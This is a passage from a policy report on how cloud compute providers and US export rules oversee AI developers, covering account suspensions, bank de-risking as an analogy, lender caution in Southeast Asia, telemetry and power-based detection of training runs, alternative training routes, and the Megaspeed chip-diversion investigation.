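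A provider can therefore learn something about misuse without reading a customer's files. But Microsoft had the newspaper report to guide its search. Microsoft took seven weeks to act, and by then the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere. A developer with seven weeks' warning could probably finish a training run or copy its weights to another provider.

In a more recent case, on 19 May 2026, Google mistakenly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other businesses' software. Railway isn't an AI developer, but it depended on rented computers in much the same way. Its monitoring system raised the alarm at 22:10 UTC, and its engineers discovered the suspension nine minutes later. Railway's staff filed an urgent request and contacted their account manager at Google. Khanduri and De Arkland report on Railway's blog that the company regained access to the account at 22:29.

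The suspension ended less than 20 minutes after the first alarm, but it had stopped all of Railway's machines on Google Cloud, and the company's disks were still inaccessible when the account came back. Some customers couldn't wait, and one moved its business software to Microsoft's cloud in an emergency, according to InfoQ (2026). Railway accepted responsibility for designing its system so that one provider's action could take down the whole platform.

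Railway reported that an automated action had "incorrectly" flagged its account along with many others. According to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details*, the other customers had no warning either, and Railway complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage with the problem. Google did not publicly explain the suspension.

The same mistake could badly disrupt a training run. Developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished weights, called a checkpoint, so they can resume after a failure. A developer that can't reach the disks holding its checkpoints can't restart. If it were renting 3,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, every idle hour would cost $7,500, and it would also lose any work done since the last checkpoint. An account manager might help a customer of that size quickly, but a team renting eight chips may not have an account manager.

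The known disputes between cloud companies and AI developers have been about data and rival models, not about whether a model was dangerous. In June 2024, AWS looked into whether the AI search company Perplexity was breaking AWS's rules by collecting text from websites that had tried to block it. In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of data through OpenAI's service.

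No cloud provider is publicly known to have stopped a training run on safety grounds. Amazon's reported warning about the Fable jailbreak is perhaps the closest example, but it concerned a model Anthropic had already released.

Cloud companies may refuse some customers without announcing it. Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that it had turned down customers whose proposed uses would have broken its acceptable-use policy. Its experts reviewed doubtful cases before deciding. Amazon didn't name the customers or say how many there were, so outsiders can't judge whether it was right to refuse them.

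### Whether providers should make these rules

Private rules can work much faster than public ones. Amazon cut off Parler about a day and a half after announcing its decision, while the Commerce Department took more than two years to draft its rule on customer identification. Speed is especially useful if a developer is about to finish training a dangerous model. But Google also acted quickly when it made its mistake with Railway. Providers could avoid some of these mistakes by having a person approve any suspension of a large customer, unless an attack is already under way. Approval might take an hour, so providers would still act far faster than a regulator.

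Providers also know more about computing than most government agencies, and Amazon has lawyers, scientists and policy staff to review difficult customers. This is a good reason to trust them to notice a large training run, but a weaker reason to trust them to judge the model, since someone who understands data centers may not know whether a model could help make a pathogen. A hyperscaler could hire biologists or ask a government institute to do the testing, but a neocloud with 50 employees probably couldn't afford its own experts.

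A provider can also use its contracts to treat customers in different countries alike. It could ask the Warsaw and San Francisco startups the same safety questions, whoever owns them. It could also ask customers who use its foreign data centers, without waiting for the host countries to pass a law.

Each provider's rules apply only to its own customers, so a developer refused by one provider can try another. Parler needed about five weeks to find a new host and get back online, and a developer with money and an ordinary training plan might need less time. Cloud companies could make switching harder by agreeing on common rules. But competitors that jointly refuse a customer may break antitrust law, and a startup that all of them refused by mistake would have no other provider to use.

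Critics can reasonably complain that the rules are vague. AWS bans encouraging "other serious harm" and can suspend a customer whose activity "could" expose AWS to liability, which might describe almost any ambitious AI company. AWS might reply that precise lists go out of date, while its generally worded 2021 policy can still apply to AI agents, which hardly anyone used then. That is a fair defence, but AWS could still publish examples. Google already does so for AI agents, and could do the same for training a model with hacking abilities.

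Vague rules are a bigger problem when providers don't publish their decisions, because developers can't learn from past ones. Developers also may not know who made a decision. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in December 2010, just after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had contacted the company about it. Amazon denied that a government inquiry was the reason and said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms, but outsiders had no good way to check.

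Providers have some good reasons for saying little. A public accusation could ruin a startup that later turned out to be innocent, and details of how a provider detects abuse would help hackers avoid detection. But Microsoft explained its decision about the Israeli unit without publishing the unit's data. Cloud companies could also report each year how many AI developers they suspended, for what broad reasons, and how often they reversed a suspension.

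The most serious objection to these rules is that providers write them partly for their own benefit. The AWS and Google terms that deal most directly with building AI models protect the companies' own models from imitation. Google can suspend its AI services immediately if it suspects that a customer is using them to build a rival, but it has no equally specific rule against training a model that could help with biological weapons. Google, which sells competing models, also decides whether a customer has broken the rule against building rivals.

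Providers can answer that they spent heavily on their models and are entitled to stop customers from copying them. That is reasonable up to a point, and a startup that trains from scratch on rented chips can mostly avoid these terms. But the companies' commercial interests won't necessarily lead them to write good safety rules, because a provider loses money if a customer copies its model but, at least until something goes wrong, earns money by renting chips to a customer training a dangerous one.

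## What banks' dropping of risky customers suggests for cloud providers

A provider worried about one customer can investigate it or stop serving all customers like it. Banks have often dropped whole groups of customers, especially firms that send migrants' money home. Regulators call this de-risking. Cloud companies haven't had comparable duties long enough to produce much evidence, so banking gives the best clues about how they might treat small AI developers.

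### What counts as de-risking

According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy* (2023), de-risking occurs when financial institutions drop or restrict customers "indiscriminately" by broad category instead of analysing and managing the risk of each. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2014), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, similarly describes banks ending relationships "to avoid, rather than manage, risk". Congress's definition in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 also covers refusing to open an account, and turning away a single customer whose risk the bank could have managed.

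Banks can still refuse customers. Money Laundering Bulletin's *FATF warns against wholesale de-risking* explains that FATF's standards call for banks to close accounts case by case, when they cannot reduce the risk any other way. FATF added that a risk-based approach does not mean "zero failure", so a bank that checks carefully and is still deceived has not necessarily done anything wrong.

A Malaysian neocloud would be justified in refusing a Singapore startup if, after two weeks on its ownership papers, it still couldn't tell who controls the startup's Cayman Islands parent. But it would be de-risking if it refused all startups with a Chinese founder without checking who owns them.

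A policy of never renting to companies headquartered in China is harder to classify. It goes further than the remote access rule, which still allows small rentals to these companies, but a neocloud with a small legal team may have good reasons to avoid the licensing work.

### Why banks drop whole groups

A money-transfer firm needs a bank account to collect cash from many people, often migrant workers, and send it to their relatives abroad. The bank sees large combined payments but not the individual senders, so it has to rely on the firm's checks, much as a cloud provider relies on a reseller's checks on its customers.

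Missing a case of money laundering can be very expensive for a bank. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle American charges that included letting drug cartels launder money. A bank that keeps an honest money-transfer firm as a customer earns only the account fees, while most of the benefit goes to families in Somalia or Haiti. Until recently, a bank that closed an honest firm's account had little to fear from regulators.

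Reviewing each firm separately takes skilled staff, who have to repeat the work as the firm's business changes. A research note from the Financial Services Consumer Panel describes a shortcut, in which institutions assume that every customer in a high-risk sector is high-risk. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 British money-transfer businesses that it would close their accounts. The next year New Zealand's Kiwibank decided to drop all money-transfer firms whose business models did not fit its appetite for risk, and to accept no new ones of that kind.

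### A simple model of the decision

A provider will drop a customer when

profit < review cost + (probability of a violation × penalty)

"Profit" here means what the provider would lose by refusing the customer. The probability is the chance that the customer breaks the rules and the provider is harmed as a result. The numbers below are invented to show which changes matter.

Suppose a money-transfer firm brings a bank $15,000 a year. Reviewing the firm costs $12,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million penalty, which adds an expected cost of $10,000. On average, the bank would be $7,000 better off without the firm, even though the firm is 99.9 percent likely to cause no trouble.

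The Singapore startup wants 1,500 H100s for 90 days, a rental worth $8.1 million at the assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. But the neocloud would lose much less by refusing, because chips are scarce and another tenant might take them within a week. A week's rent is $630,000, and a careful ownership review costs $20,000. If the startup turned out to be a restricted customer, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might block the neocloud's next order of chips, costing it perhaps $40 million. The neocloud might put the chance of that at 1 percent for a startup with clear ownership and 5 percent for one with a confusing Cayman parent.

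A much smaller team wants eight chips for a month. This is far below the remote access rule's limit, so the chance of a penalty might be 1 in 100,000.

| Customer | Loss from refusing | Review cost | Expected penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money-transfer firm | $15,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 | Drop |
| Same firm, with a safe harbour | $15,000 | $12,000 | $0 | Keep |
| Same firm, with a cheaper check | $15,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | Keep |
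| Startup with clear ownership | $630,000 | $20,000 | $400,000 | Keep |
| Startup with unclear ownership | $630,000 | $20,000 | $2 million | Drop |
| Same startup, with a safe harbour | $630,000 | $20,000 | $0 | Keep |
| Same startup, with a cheaper check | $630,000 | $5,000 | $2 million | Drop |
| Eight-chip team, full review | $3,360 | $20,000 | $400 | Drop |
| Eight-chip team, automated check | $3,360 | $39 | $400 | Keep |

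A safe harbour is a legal promise not to penalise a provider that has carried out certain checks. It can make a provider willing to serve the startup with unclear ownership. Cheaper checks would not, because almost all of the cost of serving that startup comes from the possible penalty. The eight-chip team poses a tiny risk, but no provider can afford to have a lawyer read its papers, so it needs checks that cost something like the $39 the Commerce Department estimated in 2024.

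A more informative check could also help the startup. If BIS confirmed where the startup was headquartered, and this cut the risk to 0.5 percent, the expected penalty would fall to $200,000 and the neocloud would keep the customer. This may be better than a safe harbour, which could encourage providers to complete the required checks and ignore any other warning signs.

The result also depends heavily on the market for chips. If the neocloud had no other customer and the chips would sit idle for the full 90 days, refusing would cost it up to $8.1 million, and it would accept even the startup with unclear ownership. If another customer could start the same day, refusing would cost nothing, so the need for any review would be a reason to refuse. Banks are rarely in this position because one more account doesn't usually take another customer's place. A chip shortage could therefore make cloud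 companies quicker than banks to drop awkward customers.

### What happened in banking

Some of the best data concern correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account for another so the second can make payments abroad. Rice, von Peter and Boar, in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020), used records from the payment network SWIFT and found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments grew. The decline was greater in countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money.

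That pattern fits de-risking, but it also fits banks avoiding real danger. Mergers and low profits would have closed some of these links anyway.

Surveys give more direct evidence about money-transfer firms. In 2015 the World Bank published answers from 13 governments, 25 banks and 82 money-transfer firms. Twenty-eight percent of the firms said they could no longer get banking services, as did 45 percent of their agents. These numbers may be too high for the whole industry, because a firm that had just lost its account had more reason to answer.

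The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) used a stronger design in 2018, surveying a representative sample of banks. It estimated that 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk. The same share had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew closer regulatory oversight. The second finding is better evidence of de-risking, since closing an account for money-laundering risk can be justified.

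In a separate 2018 study, GAO interviewed 12 firms that sent money to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All 12 had lost bank accounts or faced restrictions in the previous ten years, and nine had turned to methods outside the banking system, such as cash couriers. Twelve firms serving fragile countries can't represent the whole industry, but their experience supports the US Treasury's worry that de-risking pushes money out of the regulated system, where it is harder for investigators to follow.

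Orrick's *Treasury announces strategy to address financial institution de-risking* (2023) reports that the Treasury's 2023 strategy found banks most often dropped small and medium-sized money-transfer businesses. In Britain, the FCA's *De-risking* also lists charities and financial technology companies among those affected, so a firm can have trouble with banks because its business is new or because it handles cash.

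### How much anti-money-laundering rules are to blame

The US Treasury concluded that profitability was "the primary factor" in banks' decisions to drop risky customers, as Thomson Reuters reports. Some lawyers were unconvinced. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) criticizes the Treasury's account of the causes, and Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* (2023) argues that the strategy downplays the government's role in driving these decisions.

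Both explanations can be true. In the model, the bank drops the money-transfer firm because serving it is unprofitable, but it is unprofitable only because of the review and the possible penalty. It would be more useful to know how many of these customers banks would have kept if the rules had been cheaper to follow, but a survey of bankers' reasons is not a good way to find out. FATF also mentions causes that have little to do with money laundering, including capital requirements and banks' anxiety after the 2008 financial crisis.

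The wider effects are mixed too. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that countries received up to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments after FATF listed them as having weak controls. But *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) examined FATF's blacklist and found no fall in international bank flows on average. And the World Bank's average price for sending money abroad dropped from nearly 10 percent of the amount in 2009 to a little over 7 percent in 2015, when complaints about de-risking peaked. De-risking can therefore ruin particular firms while barely affecting market-wide averages.

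### Operation Choke Point and the fair banking order

Governments can also cause de-risking without writing a rule. In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, which pursued fraudulent merchants through the banks and payment processors that handled their money. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of "high-risk" types of merchant that included lawful gun sellers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes.

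Payday lenders complained that banks were dropping them because of this pressure, and some sued. The FDIC withdrew its list in July 2014, and the Justice Department confirmed in August 2017 that the operation was over. Reviews by internal watchdogs in 2015 were less critical of the officials than the lenders had been. The FDIC's inspector general called the agency's part in the operation inconsequential, but found that the list had given some bank executives the impression that the FDIC discouraged them from serving those merchants. That impression may have harmed payday lenders looking for a bank as much as a ban would have.

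On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It told regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer's bad name will hurt the bank. It also told them to look for banks that had dropped people over their politics, religion or lawful business. That October, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a rule to stop their examiners from criticising banks on reputational grounds. In December 2025, the OCC reported that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, including oil, firearms and cryptocurrency.

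Many of those restrictions came from banks' own environmental or social policies, so they are weak evidence of the effect of anti-money-laundering penalties. The order also doesn't apply to cloud companies. But Choke Point is a useful warning for them. If officials let providers know that they worry about models with hacking abilities, a cautious provider might drop every security startup, and the officials could truthfully deny having asked it to.

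### How far the comparison with cloud providers holds

Larger AI developers are worth much more to cloud providers than money-transfer firms are to banks. A neocloud has good reason to spend $20,000 reviewing an $8.1 million contract, so providers are less likely to drop developers near the frontier. A team with eight chips is more exposed because its business is worth little to its provider, much as a money-transfer firm's is to a bank.

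Market concentration makes the comparison more worrying. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, but few want money-transfer firms as customers, so one bank's decision can have a large effect. When Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of Somali money-transfer firms in 2015, it was handling most of the money sent from the United States to Somalia. Cloud computing has a few hyperscalers and many neoclouds, but a developer that one of them turns away may still struggle to find another. Most of them buy their chips from Nvidia and need the same agency's permission in many countries, and because they all fear the same penalty, they may all avoid the same customers.

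Before a training run, developers can switch providers fairly easily or look abroad, so a refusal harms them less than losing a bank account would, at least if they have money. Once a run has started, switching is much harder. A customer dropped by a bank can still move money by cash courier, but a developer that has lost its chips has no equivalent and has to wait until it finds more.

The remote access rule is clearer than anti-money-laundering law about what it restricts. A bank has to judge whether a payment looks suspicious, while a neocloud mainly has to find out where a company is based and count its chips. This should reduce de-risking, because a provider can quickly clear a startup in Warsaw. The rule helps less when a customer has a Cayman parent or the provider has several sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider asking BIS to change the limit and the way it adds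 up chips across sites, which suggests that even the chip count is uncertain. A provider worried about unsafe models rather than Chinese customers has no legal definition to rely on.

The standard of fault also differs. American sanctions law imposes strict liability, so a bank can be penalised for dealing with a sanctioned person even if it didn't know. Regulators can also penalise a bank for a weak anti-money-laundering programme without proving that anyone laundered money. The remote access rule requires "knowledge", so a neocloud deceived by a customer's good forgeries faces a much lower risk of penalty. That should make providers more willing to accept customers they are unsure about.

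But a knowledge standard can discourage providers from asking questions. Each question the neocloud asks may turn up a fact that it then can't ignore, such as a director who lives in Hangzhou. Since deliberately not asking is no defence, some providers may decide it is safest to refuse customers at the outset, on the basis of a name or a country. The five-country chip licence gives providers no such reason to avoid asking, because it doesn't depend on what anyone knows about the tenants.

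### Signs that providers are refusing AI customers

Before November 2026, Chinese companies seem to have been welcome customers in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in May that they had reserved much of the region's planned AI computing power in contracts lasting five to seven years. American AI companies had been more restrictive about their own models. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. The ban applied to Anthropic's finished models, and a startup could still rent chips to train its own.

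Since the remote access rule took effect, most reports of caution have been about lenders. Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy chips, so a bank that doubts a tenant can stop a data center from serving it. The main reported cases are these:

| Borrower | Site and expected customer | What lenders reportedly did |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Malaysia; ByteDance among others | Asked for stricter compliance terms, delaying a $6.6 billion loan |
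| Digital Halo | Malaysia; Alibaba | At least one bank declined a $372 million loan |
| GMI Cloud | Thailand; Tencent | A private credit fund stepped back from a $300 million loan |
| PaleBlueDot | South Korea; Xiaohongshu | Asked whether the site needs a US licence |
| Zankore | Indonesia; no customer named | Asked whether it can legally receive and use the chips; a loan of up to $3.1 billion has stalled |

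The first three cases come from The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026), which gives no sources for them. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) gives some support for the Bridge case, citing a Bloomberg report that Citi and JPMorgan added export terms to the loan. The other two cases appear in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story that relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the loans.

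The cases of Digital Halo and GMI Cloud most resemble de-risking, because lenders withdrew from projects with Chinese customers instead of setting conditions. But the lenders may have assessed the projects carefully and decided that they might not get licences. Zankore's difficulty seems to come mainly from its location, since the five-country chip licence covers Indonesia.

Data center owners have also dropped at least one tenant, but for reasons specific to it. DayOne, a Singapore data center company, is ending its contracts with a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed that had rented 18 megawatts of capacity, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the account (*DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The United States had just put Megaspeed and six related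 companies on a trade blacklist. Malaysia then told data centers not to serve any of the seven, Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Dropping a company because the government has named it is an ordinary refusal. Bridge was more cautious, removing Megaspeed in February, after an American investigation had begun but before the blacklisting, though its decision still concerned one company.

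Other accounts are forecasts. A lawyer quoted by AsiaOne thinks that data centers may ask customers to name everyone who will use their chips and to report changes of ownership. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The rating agency S&P expects data center operators to lose customers and have more trouble paying their debts, according to Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026). *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba has warned that the rule could affect its expansion abroad, but that the company was still working out how.

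The economist Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that the rule's limit is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. That is probably right for data centers whose main tenants are Chinese. But the limit counts only what restricted customers rent, so a large data center with one small Chinese tenant could stay under it.

There is also evidence against a general retreat. The bankers and analysts quoted by AsiaOne still find lending to the right borrowers lucrative, and Nvidia has offered guarantees that could limit lenders' losses. Data center borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region had raised $36.9 billion by 2 December, 45 percent more than in 2025. But nearly all of that money was borrowed before the rule, so the total can't show how lenders are reacting to it.

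The Chinese customers in these reports are among the country's largest technology companies. No public report since 2024 describes a cloud provider turning away AI developers for being small, or a whole nationality beyond what export law restricts. Two and a half weeks is very little time for such cases to appear, and a neocloud that ignored a startup's price request would leave no record. The questions lawyers expect data centers to start asking would go to every tenant, so a small developer in Jakarta with no Chinese owners may face the extra paperwork well before any provider turns it away.

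## Whether these checks work

A check on a compute provider works if it changes what a developer does. The provider has to see the relevant facts about the customer, the provider or a regulator has to act on them, and the developer must have no easy way to get computing power elsewhere.

A weakness at any step limits the whole system. Suppose providers recognise 98 percent of the training runs a rule covers, half the developers concerned stay with providers that check, and officials act on one report in five. The rule would then affect about 10 percent of the runs it covers. Only the first of these figures is based on an experiment. Perfect detection would barely raise that 10 percent, while acting on twice as many reports would double it. The true share could be lower, because developers with something to hide have the most reason to leave providers that check.

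### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of several more. They found that providers already collect most of the useful information, because they use it for billing and maintenance.

| What the provider has | What it can show | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, login locations | Who the customer claims to be | Customers can fake much of it |
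| Number of chips and hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Very hard to fake, because the bill depends on it |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Customers can change the pattern, usually at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | As above, and only some providers collect it |
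| Code, data and model weights | What the model is for | Providers normally can't look |

A customer's identity is the most important item for the remote access rule and one of the easiest to fake. For large customers, Heim and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on the owners of high-risk clients. A cloud provider could afford such a report on an $8 million rental, but it might not show where a Cayman Islands company is really headquartered.

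Billing records are reliable but give only a rough measure of how much computation a customer performed. A customer that rents 3,000 H100s for 90 days could perform at most 2.3 × 10^25 operations, if every chip ran at full speed throughout. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, the total is 9.2 × 10^24. The EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between these totals, so the provider would need readings from the chips to estimate whether the customer had crossed it.

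Encryption hides the contents of a job from the cloud provider but not its size. Customers can encrypt stored data, and newer chips can also hide data while it is being processed. The provider still knows how many chips are running, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them, so encryption does little to hinder checks that count chips.

### Telling training from other work

In 2024, Heim and colleagues worried that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high for a system that reports customers to a regulator. Newer methods are more accurate. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 162 different jobs, including training, running finished models, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine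 kinds of chip. Their software separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, though it did worse when they disguised the training.

The software also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the jobs that were not training, which matters when few customers train models. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 customers were training, the software would flag nearly all of them, along with about 30 who were doing something else, so most of the flags would be wrong. That is tolerable if the provider calls flagged customers, but not if it suspends them. A provider could avoid most of the false alarms by checking only customers with several hundred chips or more.

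These readings are useful when a provider wants to check a tenant, because the provider controls the machines. An inspector who suspects the provider needs a measurement that the provider can't falsify. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software trained on the recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Training workloads stood out mainly because the chip's power draw changes when it updates the weights.

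An inspector could also measure a whole building's power use, which rises and falls in a rhythm during a training run because the chips pause about once a second to share their corrections. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a way to detect this rhythm. Their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The method needs only a meter that takes two readings a second. They found that hiding a run from the meter was possible but generally expensive, and watching for a full day caught most hidden runs.

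None of these tests closely resembled a commercial cluster with thousands of chips and many tenants. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip, Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated their data center. However, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of real cloud data centers in which training left only about 3 percent of the power supply to spare, because the chips all peaked together, while inference left about 21 percent. A provider could probably notice a difference that large, although reinforcement learning would be harder to recognise.

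A more basic limit is that recognising training doesn't show what the model can do. Training a translation model and training a hacking model of the same size would produce much the same power readings. These researchers also didn't try to distinguish recommender systems from language models, which a provider would need to do to police the exemption in the remote access rule. Most of that rule depends on who the customer is and how many chips it rents, so better detection of training would do little to help enforce it.

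### Where else a developer can train

A developer that does not want to answer a provider's questions can buy its own chips, use a foreign cloud, spread its work over several providers or join a training run over the internet. Most developers who do these things have ordinary reasons, such as price. How much each route matters for regulation depends on how large a model it can support.

Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is a useful yardstick. Its training took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, judging by comparisons in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Frontier training runs have probably grown since then, so the percentages below are more likely too high than too low.

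| Route | Largest known example | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned hardware | Grok 4 itself | 5 × 10^26 | 100% |
| Owned hardware on a smaller scale | DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.7% |
| Foreign cloud | No published run; Humain's full chip allowance, used for 90 days | 2.7 × 10^26 (possible) | About half |
| Several data centers | Google's first Gemini model | 2 to 5 × 10^25 | A tenth or less |
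| The internet | Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.1% |

Frontier developers can avoid cloud providers' checks by owning their hardware, but few small developers can afford to. DeepSeek could because its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built its own clusters. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would cost about $61 million before networking, buildings and electricity. The seller would still know who bought the chips, though not how the buyer used them.

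Some developers are given their computing power. In September 2026, the Marin project began training a model with compute donated by a charitable foundation, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model uses 23 billion of its weights at a time and was to train on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so the run needs about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Open Athena calls this the largest open, publicly viewable training run in history, but its compute is only 2.5 percent of California's threshold.

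Foreign clouds have become a much better option in three years for developers trying to avoid American checks. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted 187 cloud regions run by six hyperscalers in October 2023 and found that only nine offered H100s, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Since then, Washington has approved up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain in Saudi Arabia alone. In 90 days, 35,000 of these chips could do about half the computation used to train Grok 4. But Humain accepted American security and reporting conditions to get them, so a developer that rents abroad may still face American checks.

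Companies that own several data centers can also split a run between them. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, consider the method as a way for Europe to train advanced models without needing enough power and chips in one place. No frontier model is publicly known to have been trained across several unrelated commercial providers. Each provider would see only part of such a run, so they or a regulator would have to compare records. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total amount of computing.

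Training over the internet is furthest from the frontier. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that anyone with suitable hardware could contribute. Participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold so that ordinary internet connections could carry them. The model scored 67 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 66 percent for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 from 2023. This was an improvement on 2025, when *Distributed and Decentralised Training* noted that such models did worse than others of their size.

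In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest active network for training AI over the internet had about one three-hundredth of the computing speed of a frontier data center. The compute used in internet training had been growing about 20-fold a year, while compute used in frontier training had been growing about fivefold. If both rates held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will, because volunteers would have to contribute an enormous number of chips.

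Rules on large cloud providers should remain relevant to frontier training for some years. They are less certain to reach small developers, who can do useful work with far less computing power. Covenant-72B was trained with about a seventh as much as V3, and a provider that rented eight chips to one participant in that training would have seen only a minor customer.

### What happened with Megaspeed

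Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that obtained Nvidia chips, shows how slowly officials can act even after they become suspicious. According to a timeline that the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published on 16 November, Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring suggested that someone might be diverting chips. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

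The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The article found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed about a year and a half after the inspection.

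Megaspeed says that it ran a "legitimate and lawful business" and that Huang left in August 2025. Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They did warn her for knowingly playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

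The American departments did not say how many chips were involved. The Information has reported more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China connected with Huang, but the departments have not confirmed that figure.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the request for records, which is some evidence that indirect regulation can work. But Megaspeed kept the chips it already had and went on renting data center space. Megaspeed was also a provider itself, and requiring providers to check their customers does little good when the provider is the one under suspicion. Independent power meters could help in such cases.

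Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips, which is different from renting them in place to Chinese customers. The known rentals to Chinese developers generally broke no American rule at the time. In November 2025, for example, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had arranged to use advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia. After the remote access rule, banks began questioning some data center loans, but those sites were meant to serve much larger companies, such as ByteDance in Malaysia. These deals show that Chinese companies wanted foreign computing power, but not whether providers would have caught a violation.

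*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the remote access rule as the first policy response to the scandal over ties between Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, and Alice Huang. The rule would apply to large rentals like those in Malaysia. But export law already prohibited sending the chips to China without a licence, so if Megaspeed did that, the problem was enforcement.

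Some former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). The departments reply that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, involving chips allegedly worth billions of dollars. Without an estimate of how many chips smugglers moved, these cases don't show what share the authorities caught.

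### How much BIS can inspect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is small for its job. Its staff cover many goods besides AI chips, from machine tools to aircraft parts. GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between the 2013 and 2024 fiscal years, and that it had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

Export control officers do much of the work abroad. In June 2025, the head of BIS wanted to increase their number from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By its next budget request, BIS had 25 officers and wanted more than 65, as Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports. BIS also asked for 290 more enforcement agents. In total, the agency requested $450 million, up from $235 million, and 1,077 additional positions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

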